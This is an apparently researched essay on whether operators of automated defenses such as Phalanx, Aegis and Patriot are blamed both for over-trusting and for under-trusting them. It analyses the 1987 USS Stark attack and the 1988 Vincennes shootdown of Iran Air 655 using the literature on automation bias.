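# Operators blamed both for over-trusting and for under-trusting automated defenses

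## Automated defenses, their operators and the two ways to be wrong

An automated defense is a weapon system that can detect, classify and engage incoming missiles or aircraft with little or no human action, depending on its mode. The US Navy first installed its Phalanx gun on a ship in 1980, and the Army fielded its Patriot missile batteries in 1984. Operators of such systems have since been blamed both for failing to fire and for firing at the wrong target. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the captain and the weapons officer received letters of reprimand for the ship's "lack of readiness". Less than fourteen months later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard, which its crew had mistaken for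 an Iranian F-14. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) details the crew's mistakes.

Whether operators face blame no matter how much they trust an automated defense depends on what the system was doing, what they relied on it for, and what counts as blame. "Operator" here means anyone whose decisions set or use the system in action, from the sailor at a console to the commanding officer.

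### What the machines do and what they leave to people

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that serves as a ship's last defense against missiles that get past its other defenses. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only deployed weapon of its class that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill on its own. Aegis is a much larger system, made up of the radar, computers, displays and missiles that together run a cruiser's air defense. Patriot is the Army's land-based counterpart.

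*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Aegis and Patriot and finds that the two systems function very similarly. The table below adds Phalanx.

| System and mode | What the machine does | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, stand-by | Engages nothing until someone changes the mode | Everything, starting with noticing the threat |
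| Phalanx, manual | Finds a target, judges it a threat, recommends firing | The decision to fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds, judges and fires | A chance to interrupt |
| Aegis or Patriot, manual identification | Tracks the contact | Labelling it friend, unknown or hostile |
| Aegis "Auto SM"; Patriot semi-automatic | Picks out threatening targets | The decision to fire |
| Aegis "Auto-Special"; Patriot automatic | Fires on any track that meets set parameters | A chance to halt the engagement |

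The important difference between the last two rows is what happens when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. An operator who fails to act out of distraction or doubt therefore causes a missed engagement (no shot at a real attacker) in semi-automatic mode and a launch, justified or not, in automatic mode.

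In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the control logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything inbound there could be treated as a target, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and ambiguous tracks. The borrowed logic gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it began. The Army first told crews not to use the mode at all, but they switched it on in 1991 because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for a person to approve each step. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

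Choosing a mode is itself a decision to trust the machine or not, and it usually comes before any target appears. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that his ship normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That is a perfectly intelligible reason. It accepts a higher risk of missing a real missile in return for a lower risk of killing a stranger. (On the night itself the gun was further back still, in stand-by, according to the investigation file that the U.S. Navy (2018) released.)

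The person at the console doesn't always choose how much to rely on the system. The Army's doctrine and training leaned towards trusting the system, while the Navy's leaned towards human judgment, with several sailors checking a track's identity even when Aegis could label it alone. An operator who relies too much on a machine may therefore be doing what the service taught. A mode that officially keeps a human in charge may also not do so in practice. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that the official requirement for "positive human control" can amount to "a warm body at the system's control station".

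### Four outcomes

Whatever the mode, an encounter ends in one of four ways.

| | The contact is a real attacker | The contact is friendly, neutral or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **The defense fires** | Rightly fired | Wrongly fired (a wrongful engagement) |
| **The defense holds** | Wrongly held (a missed engagement) | Rightly held |

The crew has to decide quickly whether to trust the system, without knowing whether it is right. The captain of the Vincennes decided to shoot about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

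The table uses "rightly" and "wrongly" to describe how a decision turned out, so a sensible decision can be listed as wrong and a careless one as right. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took roughly this view of the Vincennes. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, he called the shootdown a tragic accident and held that the captain had no other prudent course, given what the captain believed at the time.

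Good outcomes leave much less of a record. The day before the Vincennes fired, another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned off an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. Crowe's endorsement mentions this in one sentence. Patriot crews made eleven ballistic-missile engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, by Hawley's count, and the Army's inquiry was into the two engagements that destroyed friendly aircraft. Anyone who learns about operators only from inquiries will see many bad outcomes and hardly any of the occasions on which the same habits worked.

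### Trust in what?

Operators over-trust automation when they rely on it more than its reliability in the situation warrants, and under-trust it when they rely on it less than that. Reliability can vary with the situation. Patriot's reputation after 1991, for example, rested on its use against ballistic missiles, which was little evidence of how well it would tell aircraft from missiles in crowded airspace.

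It also matters which part of the system the operator is relying on. The sensor picture shows that an object is present and gives its height and speed. The classification identifies the object as an airliner, a fighter or a missile. Automatic firing lets the system act on that classification without the crew's approval. A crew can rely too much on one of these and too little on another.

The Vincennes is a good example, though accounts of it conflict. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff. In his endorsement, Crowe agrees about the climb, since the recorded sensor data were accurate, but he adds that nobody ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to do that themselves. Crowe was much closer to the evidence and is probably right. Aegis could apply preset rules to label a track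 friend, unknown or hostile, but those labels did not distinguish an Airbus from an F-14. So the crew made too little use of accurate sensor data and relied on a classification that one of them had made.

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, because they wanted a "second look" before launching a missile. They now trusted automatic firing less, but the system was still just as likely to misclassify targets. When a false missile track appeared and the launchers returned to ready, a battery destroyed an American F-18.

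In a 1997 review of research on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Misuse leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse commonly follows false alarms, which are frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. If attackers are rare enough, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function with little thought for the people who must supervise it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in a designer's or manager's decision.

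Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, that the same operator often makes both errors. Hawley, whose main complaint is that the Army trusted Patriot naively, also warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who supervise the system too closely and give it too little latitude could be overwhelmed.

Over-trust often produces wrongful engagements and under-trust missed ones, but each can also produce the opposite error. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated cue in place of checking other evidence. In an error of commission, the human follows a wrong instruction. In an error of omission, the human does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, which in air defense means a missed engagement caused by too much trust. Doubt about the equipment can also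 push a crew towards firing. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes, a wrongful engagement, as a case of bias *against* the automation. They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual which warned sailors that their identification friend or foe equipment (a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers) might well be malfunctioning, and told them to assume an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

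An inquiry therefore cannot tell from the outcome whether an operator trusted too much or too little. To support either charge, it has to establish what the operator relied on and how reliable that was at the time.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gives a well-known explanation for why operators are blamed at all. She uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

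The idea grew out of earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, even as software took over most of the flying. Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots pulled the nose up into a stall. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Certification rules also shifted blame toward the pilots, because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong,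 the failure is attributed to the pilot.

Elish pairs this with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where operators acted on misleading instruments and the press blamed human error. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer's software instead of the technicians. The story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. She suggests that crumple zones form immediately after a highly publicized accident. She discusses cultural blame and leaves legal liability aside.

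The crumple zone concept fits the Vincennes only in part. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, and the magazine coverage included Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But Crowe also asked for better displays and defended the crew, which doesn't fit the concept. The Stark fits worse, because Phalanx was in stand-by and the officers were hardly taking the blame for something the gun had done. The concept also predicts only who will absorb the blame, not whether they would have escaped it by making the opposite choice.

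### What counts as blame, and two versions of the claim

"Blame" can refer to several things that may occur separately. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own choice changed the outcome. A finding of fault is an inquiry's statement that a person acted wrongly. A sanction is a formal penalty, such as a reprimand, relief from command or a court-martial. Public blame comes from the press, politicians and everyone else, and it can come at any time. *Stark Tragedy* (Summers, 1987) complains about commentators and members of Congress who doubted the captain's courage and competence before the Navy's formal hearings had opened.

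Officials can agree that a crew made an error but disagree about whether it caused the outcome. Crew members on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, while General George Crist, who endorsed the same investigation, thought the last such report might have been pivotal. Officials also disagree about whether errors deserve punishment, and how much. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for two of the Stark's officers, but the admiral who decided the matter issued only reprimands. Crowe accepted that the Vincennes crew had made errors but denied that this amounted to culpable conduct. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement, which Hawley considered unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

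The complaint that operators are in a double bind, where every available choice exposes them to blame, can take two forms.

The weak form of the claim is that operators have been blamed for both errors. One case of each is enough to establish it, and the Stark (a missed engagement) and the Vincennes (a wrongful one) more or less do so. But this shows little, because the two crews had different information and worked under different rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may warn, threaten or fire. The rules had changed because of the Stark, and commanders were now told explicitly that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Blaming both crews does not show that either was in an impossible position, just as a hospital can fairly discipline one surgeon for operating needlessly and another for failing to operate.

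The strong form of the claim is that whatever an operator does, someone will blame them for it if it ends badly. A single operator whom everyone cleared after a disaster would refute this. If the claim concerns findings of fault, Crowe's defense of the Vincennes captain is already a problem for it. If it concerns public blame, it is nearly impossible to refute, because someone will always criticize the operator, and this makes it less interesting.

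The strong form must also hold for every option the operators had, and there are usually more than two. Besides firing or doing nothing, a ship can challenge an aircraft by radio, turn to bring its weapons to bear, or launch decoys that would not harm an airliner. The Stark had decoy launchers and never used them. If an inquiry would have cleared officers who took those steps and still lost the ship, they were not in a double bind.

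## Blamed for not firing: the USS Stark

In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf as part of the US Middle East Force. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The United States stayed out of the fighting but treated Iraq almost as an ally. On the night of 17 May the Stark was in international waters, outside the war zones Iran and Iraq had declared, with about a third of its crew on watch.

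Shortly after nine o'clock, an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two Exocet missiles. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp questioned the crew in Bahrain over the next three weeks. His findings, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released, give an almost minute-by-minute account of the evening.

### The hour before the attack

The crew had about an hour's notice. An American radar plane picked up a single Iraqi fighter heading south over the water, and the destroyer USS Coontz, in port at Bahrain, relayed the track to other ships. (Sharp identified the jet as a Mirage F1, but Cooper, in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate*, argues it was another type.) The Coontz reported repeatedly that the plane was flying a "ship attack profile", the Navy's term for the path Iraqi jets took when hunting for ships.

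At about 2015 Captain Glenn Brindel stopped in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief to keep a close eye on the plane. Moncrief was in charge there as the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defense when the captain is elsewhere. (Newspapers called him the weapons officer.) Brindel went on to the bridge, and the crew began a full-power test of the engines.

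At about 2050 the technician who operated Phalanx, the ship's last-ditch gun, left for the toilet with his senior's permission but without telling Moncrief. He also ran one of the fire-control radars, which lock on to a target so that weapons can aim at it. Five minutes later Brindel asked from the bridge why the Stark's own radar did not show the Iraqi plane. An operator changed the radar's range setting and found the plane about 70 nautical miles away. By then Brindel was on his way to his cabin, and nobody told him it had been found.

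The table below shows Sharp's reconstruction of the next few minutes. The first radar lock and the distance of the first launch come from an account the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1988.

| Time | The aircraft | The Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 2102 | Is on course to pass 4 nautical miles from the ship; its radar locks on for several seconds | A petty officer tells Moncrief how close the plane will come |
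| 2103 | Is 43 miles away | The petty officer asks to send the standard radio warning; Moncrief answers, "No, wait" |
| 2104 | Keeps closing | The executive officer (second in command), Raymond Gajan, comes in on administrative business and waits for Moncrief to be free; a sailor goes to find the missing Phalanx operator |
| 2105 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices |
| 2107 | Fires the first missile from 22.5 miles | A lookout sees a bright light and takes it for a surface contact; Moncrief notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
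| 2108 | Fires the second missile | Two radio warnings go out; a sailor runs topside to arm the decoy launchers |
| 2109 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The lookout's cry of "missile inbound" reaches the combat information center but not Moncrief; a fire-control radar finally locks on to the plane |

At 2107 Moncrief also told an ensign to take over the weapons control console, which nobody was manning. Gajan was sitting at it, so the ensign had to ask him to get up.

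The missiles killed 37 sailors and injured 21. The Stark had held the same course since its radar first found the plane. It fired none of its guns, missiles or decoys, and Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. (The U.S. Naval Institute has Moncrief putting the gun into stand-by at 2108. Sharp's finding, which cites exhibits for the whole attack, is the better evidence.)

Brindel first gave the public a different account. Three days after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times, he said that he had been in the command center, that two or three minutes had passed between the second warning and the first sight of a missile, and that the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the missile struck. Sharp found that Brindel was in his cabin and that the crew sent both warnings after the first launch. A congressman looking into the attack went further than Sharp, saying that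 Moncrief had turned down the petty officer's suggestion twice, according to a June 1987 story reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012).

### Why the crew held back

Some people in the industry doubted Brindel's explanation that he kept Phalanx out of automatic because it might shoot at harmless aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* quotes them as saying that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. If they were right, the captain had a way to protect both his ship and passing aircraft.

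But even if they were wrong, Brindel's reason applies only to automatic mode. In manual mode, the gun would not have fired without a person's approval, so switching it from stand-by to manual would not have put friendly jets at risk. Other sources told the newspaper that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm in manual mode too. Neither Moncrief nor the senior technician on watch made the switch.

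Brindel gave a further reason in an interview that Time reprints, from July 1988, the day after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. He recalled that in about 1985 an American warship nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims after a radar plane passed on false information. He said senior officials drilled the story into every captain in the Gulf and urged extreme restraint. The Navy could not immediately confirm this. It would help explain Brindel's standing preference for manual mode, but it explains less about the night of the attack, when Brindel was in his cabin and Moncrief decided to wait.

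Moncrief's own reason seems to have been that Iraqi jets did this routinely. By the U.S. Naval Institute's count, they had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and no Iraqi pilot had attacked an American warship. Summers, the retired colonel who defended Brindel in the press a week after the attack, said that Iraqi and Iranian planes had often locked their radars on to American ships and always veered off when warned.

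After 330 harmless flights, the risk per flight could still be as high as roughly 1 percent, according to a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. That estimate assumes that every flight came near an American ship, which is far too generous. A 1 percent risk is nowhere near enough to justify shooting down a jet, but it is ample reason to call the pilot on the radio, which does no harm.

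The same 330 missions were dangerous to merchant ships. Iraqi pilots hit 40 ships on them, and had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf. The danger to the Stark was that one of these pilots would mistake it for something else. In February, Middle East Force staff had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Intelligence messages repeated the warning in the days before 17 May, and Brindel attended a briefing on the Iraqi flights the day before the attack. Iraqi jets flew two more such missions on the morning of the attack.

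According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), the Iraqi pilot's superiors told American investigators that he had relied on radar alone, heard no warning, and believed his target was inside the zone that Iran had closed to shipping. Iraq called the attack a mistake, and the United States accepted that explanation.

The watch on the Stark treated the plane as something to report. Ships had to file a report whenever they warned an aircraft, and the sailors in the combat information center organized to collect data for that report. Sharp found that Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the idea that the plane might attack, though the Navy knew the plane could carry a missile with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles.

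### The alarm, the gun and the data link

The Stark carried a set called the SLQ-32, which detects radar signals and identifies their sources, including a missile's homing radar. The operator at its main console had silenced the audible missile alarm because he did not trust it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he later said that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals. This matches Parasuraman and Riley's description of disuse, including false alarms as the cause.

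It is unclear whether turning off the sound mattered. The screen still showed symbols, and neither of the two operators saw one for a missile. The set's signal library included the Exocet, but the Navy admitted that the software might have been flawed or out of date, in which case the alarm would not have sounded anyway. The operator may also have missed a symbol while looking away to answer Moncrief, and a sound would have helped then.

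Phalanx is a less clear case. It had intermittently failed a routine test because of what turned out to be a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. Brindel and the head of the combat systems department knew about the failures but filed no report, because the department head considered the gun usable in a mode called "battle short" and the part they suspected was already on order. Nobody had fired the gun for training or calibration since 22 March, and the calibration was overdue. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could fire it for either purpose only in approved gunnery areas.

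The officers had some reason to doubt the gun but assumed that it would work, which is closer to over-trust than to distrust. They then left it in a mode in which it could not fire.

The crew also relied heavily on information from outside the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, newcomers to the Middle East Force came to believe that radar planes and data links were adequately monitoring the airspace, since these could track everything in the sky in real time. Operators on the radar planes labelled Iraqi jets "strike support general" instead of "hostile". The Pentagon's narrative of the attack describes the attacking plane as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi".

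The position data were good, but the plane was assumed to be friendly because of its nationality. Its nationality didn't show whether this pilot, flying at night, knew whose ship was in front of him. If the watch over-trusted anything, it was that assumption. So an operator may have relied too little on one machine while officers in the same room relied too much on a label that came over a data link.

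### What the rules required

Summers thought Brindel had no real choice about the Phalanx gun. He argued that the ship sailed under strict rules meant to prevent diplomatic incidents, and that Brindel "would have been derelict" to put the gun on automatic. If it had then shot down a friendly plane, Summers would presumably have criticized him. Summers's argument is the closest thing in the Stark case to direct evidence of a double bind, because he was the captain's friend and was not looking for someone to blame.

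The rules of engagement gave a commander "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to take all possible measures to protect the ship, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Brindel told reporters that he could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent. That is a fair summary of the rule on shooting, but the rules also listed several steps to take before shooting, none of which required hostile intent.

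A ship's crew had to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, and keep asking until they got a satisfactory answer. If the plane kept approaching without replying, they had to warn it, in set words, that it was standing into danger and might be subject to defensive measures. If that failed, the captain was to do something to attract the pilot's attention. The rules included the instruction "Do not stop after just one step." The Stark's crew sent two messages, both after the first launch, asking the pilot to identify himself. They used neither of the prescribed wordings and did not mention defensive measures.

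The Navy blacked out Sharp's opinions in the copy released in 2018, but the U.S. Naval Institute quotes them from an unclassified version the Navy issued in 1987. Sharp thought the rules were "sufficient" for the Stark to warn the jet and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself before being hit. The Institute replied, "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Commanders in the Gulf worried most about mines and political incidents, and firing on a friendly Iraqi plane would have caused a very large incident. This is a good defense of a captain who hesitates to shoot, but it does little to excuse an officer who puts off a radio call.

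The crew of another American ship had already taken the earlier steps. On 14 May an Iraqi Mirage approached the Coontz, the destroyer that relayed the track three days later. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew asked it by radio to identify itself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, but the jet never turned towards them.

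One encounter proves little about whether these steps deter anyone, because the pilot who approached the Coontz may never have meant to come closer. But it does show that the Coontz's crew, in the same force and the same week as the Stark's, read the same rules as permitting a good deal of preparation. Everything the Coontz did was reversible and would have harmed nobody aboard the plane if it had been a lost airliner.

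The U.S. Naval Institute drew up a similar list for Moncrief. He should have let the petty officer make the radio call at 2103. When the jet turned toward the ship at 2105, he should have set Phalanx to automatic, locked a fire-control radar on to the plane and changed course. A pilot might miss a radio message, but his instruments would show him that a warship's radar had locked on. The Stark's own messages suggest that it had not locked on to any aircraft since joining the force.

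Only switching to automatic carried the risk Brindel had described, and by then the crew would have faced a single jet heading straight at the ship from 32 miles away.

### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

The argument for automatic mode is that a person has too little time to approve firing. An Exocet flies at about 600 miles an hour, so one launched from 22.5 nautical miles away arrives in a little over two and a half minutes. Phalanx can destroy a missile only within about a mile, which the missile covers in six seconds. In that time the gun, at 3,000 rounds a minute, can fire at most 300 rounds. In manual mode someone has to see the recommendation and approve it in roughly those six seconds, and the Stark's Phalanx operator was not in the room.

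The Phalanx gun might not have fired even in automatic mode, because the ship's superstructure may have hidden the missiles from it. The missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow. On frigates of this class the gun sits towards the stern, on top of the helicopter hangar, and the superstructure blocks its view ahead. The missiles' path lay near the limit of what the gun could cover, and the U.S. Naval Institute thought they might have flown in along the edge of its blind zone. The Institute adds that Phalanx searches for targets even in stand-by, and that there is no sign that it detected either missile.

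A turn of about 60 degrees to the right would have brought the missiles in on the ship's side, well inside the gun's arc. The crew had around four minutes to make that turn after the jet turned towards them. So whether automatic mode would have helped depended on how they steered the ship, which had nothing to do with anyone's trust in the machine.

Even a well-placed gun might have failed. The bad wire could have spoiled its aim, although nobody found that the gun was out of action. On 14 May, the Navy had run trials off Puerto Rico in which an Aegis cruiser and a sister ship of the Stark defended against simulated Exocets. Officials reportedly rated the defenses only "adequate", and the ships lost track of the incoming missile at times.

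The decoys may have had a better chance of working. They release chaff, metallic strips that give a radar-guided missile a false target, and the U.S. Naval Institute thought they could have worked even if the crew had fired them very late. The Institute also blamed the casualties on the second missile. If so, a defense ready 20 seconds too late for the first could still have saved most of the crew. Sharp's damage survey makes this doubtful. The first missile failed to explode, but it did more damage than the second because it carried its burning propellant further into the ship.

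According to Time, the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the Stark could not have ruled out a hit, but that steps it did not take could have made one less likely. That conclusion seems right, and it means that although the officers certainly departed from procedure, it is uncertain whether those departures caused the 37 deaths.

### Findings and penalties

Sharp wrote that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the anti-air readiness of the team in the combat information center "had disintegrated". The declassified report also described a "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities. It found that the officers disagreed about how ready the ship was supposed to be. Brindel believed he had set a readiness condition called "III Yellow", while Moncrief and the ensign believed they were in "III White". Because of that belief, the ensign had not set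 up his weapons console.

The Pentagon removed Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan from their posts in June, citing a "lack of confidence in their performance". Officials told reporters privately that all three were certain to face courts-martial. A board of inquiry recommended trying Brindel and Moncrief for dereliction of duty. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, chose an "admiral's mast" instead. This is a disciplinary proceeding, one step short of a court-martial, in which a senior officer reviews the evidence and sets the penalty.

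| Officer | Role | Formal penalty | Effect on career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Brindel | Captain | Letter of reprimand | Retired at the lower rank of commander |
| Basil Moncrief | Tactical action officer | Letter of reprimand | Resigned with no pension |
| Raymond Gajan | Executive officer | Letter of admonition; removal from his post for cause | Free to stay in the Navy |

*Stark's Captain says probes should have checked others* (Black, 1987) quotes a Navy officer who said that such a letter amounts to telling an officer that their career is over. Brindel's pension was about $25,000 a year, compared with the roughly $32,000 he would have received as a captain.

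Kelso explained why he had decided against a trial. The attack was unprovoked and came from a source nobody expected to be hostile. Both officers had shown great courage in saving the ship afterwards. A long trial would add to the families' grief, and he thought it unlikely to uncover new facts. Only the first reason bears on whether the officers were at fault.

Brindel and Moncrief accepted responsibility in writing and gave up their right to a trial as part of a settlement, so no court tested the findings against them. Their admission is reasonable evidence that they expected to do badly at a court-martial, but Sharp's record of the evening is much better evidence of what they did wrong.

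The Navy punished Gajan even though he made almost no decisions. He walked in about five minutes before the first hit, looking for Moncrief, and did not ask what was going on. He had written authority to direct or relieve the tactical action officer in an emergency. The Navy judged him less culpable than the other two.

Brindel replied that the investigation "didn't go high enough". He pointed to the engine test in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*. He said that the Pacific Fleet did not let its ships run such tests in the Gulf but the Atlantic Fleet did, and that the crew's attention there had been "less than what you would want". He denied that he and Gajan had been wholly absorbed in the test.

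He had a point about who was judging him, since the policy was the Atlantic Fleet's and the admiral who reprimanded him commanded that fleet. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's most senior officer, wrote in his endorsement of Sharp's report that its main focus was "correctly on STARK itself" and that the Navy was examining the larger questions about the chain of command separately. Summers also questioned decisions made higher up, asking why commanders had let one aircraft carrier leave before its replacement arrived, which left the force without air cover.

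None of this excuses the watch. A better policy on engine tests might have left the crew less distracted, but the test was over by the time the petty officer asked to warn the jet. Summers wrote his defense before Sharp's hearings began, and parts of it have not held up. He assumed that Phalanx was in manual and that the crew had warned the pilot before he fired.

### Distrust or inattention?

If Brindel had trusted Phalanx completely and left it in automatic, with everything else the same, the petty officer would still have waited, nobody would have seen the turn, and the ship would have held its course. The gun, with a faulty wire and an overdue calibration, would then have had a few seconds to hit two missiles at the edge of its arc, and it might have stopped one of them.

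In the second scenario, Brindel distrusts automatic mode as much as ever, but the watch pays attention. The radio call goes out at 2103, when the jet is 43 miles away and has not yet turned toward the ship. The Phalanx operator is at his console with the gun in manual. Somebody sees the turn at 2105 and calls the captain, the ship swings broadside, a radar locks on to the jet and the decoys are ready. The pilot, who by Iraq's account did not know he was attacking an American ship, has several chances to find out before he fires.

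The second version looks much safer, so most of the fault was inattention, encouraged by the belief that Iraqi planes were harmless. Distrust of automation explains why Phalanx was not in automatic mode and why one alarm was silent. Keeping Phalanx out of automatic was defensible until the jet turned toward the ship, and the alarm's silence may have made no difference.

The Navy accused Brindel and Moncrief of negligence, citing "lack of readiness" and inadequate measures to protect the ship. An officer could have avoided that charge without trusting Phalanx to fire by itself. Making the radio call, turning the ship and manning the console were all possible, and none of these steps could have killed a bystander.

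## Blamed for firing: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries of 2003

The Stark's officers lost their careers for being unready, and any captain who later took a ship into the Persian Gulf would have known it. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation, Admiral Crowe wrote that the revised rules of engagement stressed captains' "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". Captains already had that responsibility under the earlier rules, so the revision mostly changed the emphasis.

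The situation in the Gulf had changed more than the rules. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, US forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms and sank or badly damaged three Iranian vessels. Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas airfield that day, and an American ship fired at one that ignored its warnings and kept coming. A captain in the summer of 1988 therefore faced Iran soon after it had fought the US Navy, whereas the Stark had faced Iraq, which Washington treated almost as an ally.

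The Vincennes left San Diego for the Gulf on 25 April with five days' notice, so it missed two exercises designed for ships going there.

### Seven minutes on 3 July

On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and warplanes. The Airbus was on a routine half-hour flight to Dubai. It climbed steadily inside its air corridor and broadcast a civilian identification code the whole way.

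The table is based on the investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Times are by the ship's clock.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0947 | 47 | Just airborne | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0950 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military signal and a possible F-14 |
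| 0951 | 28 | 7,000 | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 0952 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 0953 | 16 | 11,230 | Altitude reports to Rogers are still correct; within a minute he hears that the plane is descending |
| 0954 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
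| 0954 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit, killing all 290 people aboard |

Rogers focused on the gunboats for most of this time. At 0950 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment flew across the combat information center.

### How an airliner became an F-14

Civilian and military aircraft both answer identification queries with "Mode III" replies, but only military aircraft send "Mode II" replies. Flight 655 sent only Mode III. But about three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced it to the team.

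The reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen while it was still near the runway, and his query set began listening for replies from that spot. The set did not follow the airliner as it flew away. He had to move the listening point by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, so a reply from the ground could reach the ship.

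The crew had several chances to catch this. The tactical information coordinator, who kept track of contacts for the team, queried the plane again and got only a Mode III reply. The main Aegis computer never linked a Mode II reply to the aircraft. But Iranian military planes often sent both modes, so a missing Mode II reply did not seem conclusive. Meanwhile, a sailor had labeled the contact "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, which made one man's reading of one signal look like information from the computer.

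The supervisor also checked the airline schedule when the plane first appeared, and found no match. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 0950 Iranian time, which was 0920 by the ship's clock, but it left 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames the failed check on this delay, confusion over time zones and the darkness of the room. The crews had little practice with civilian flight schedules, which the task force had first sent to the ships five days earlier.

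An officer jumped up to suggest that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the suggestion had no further effect.

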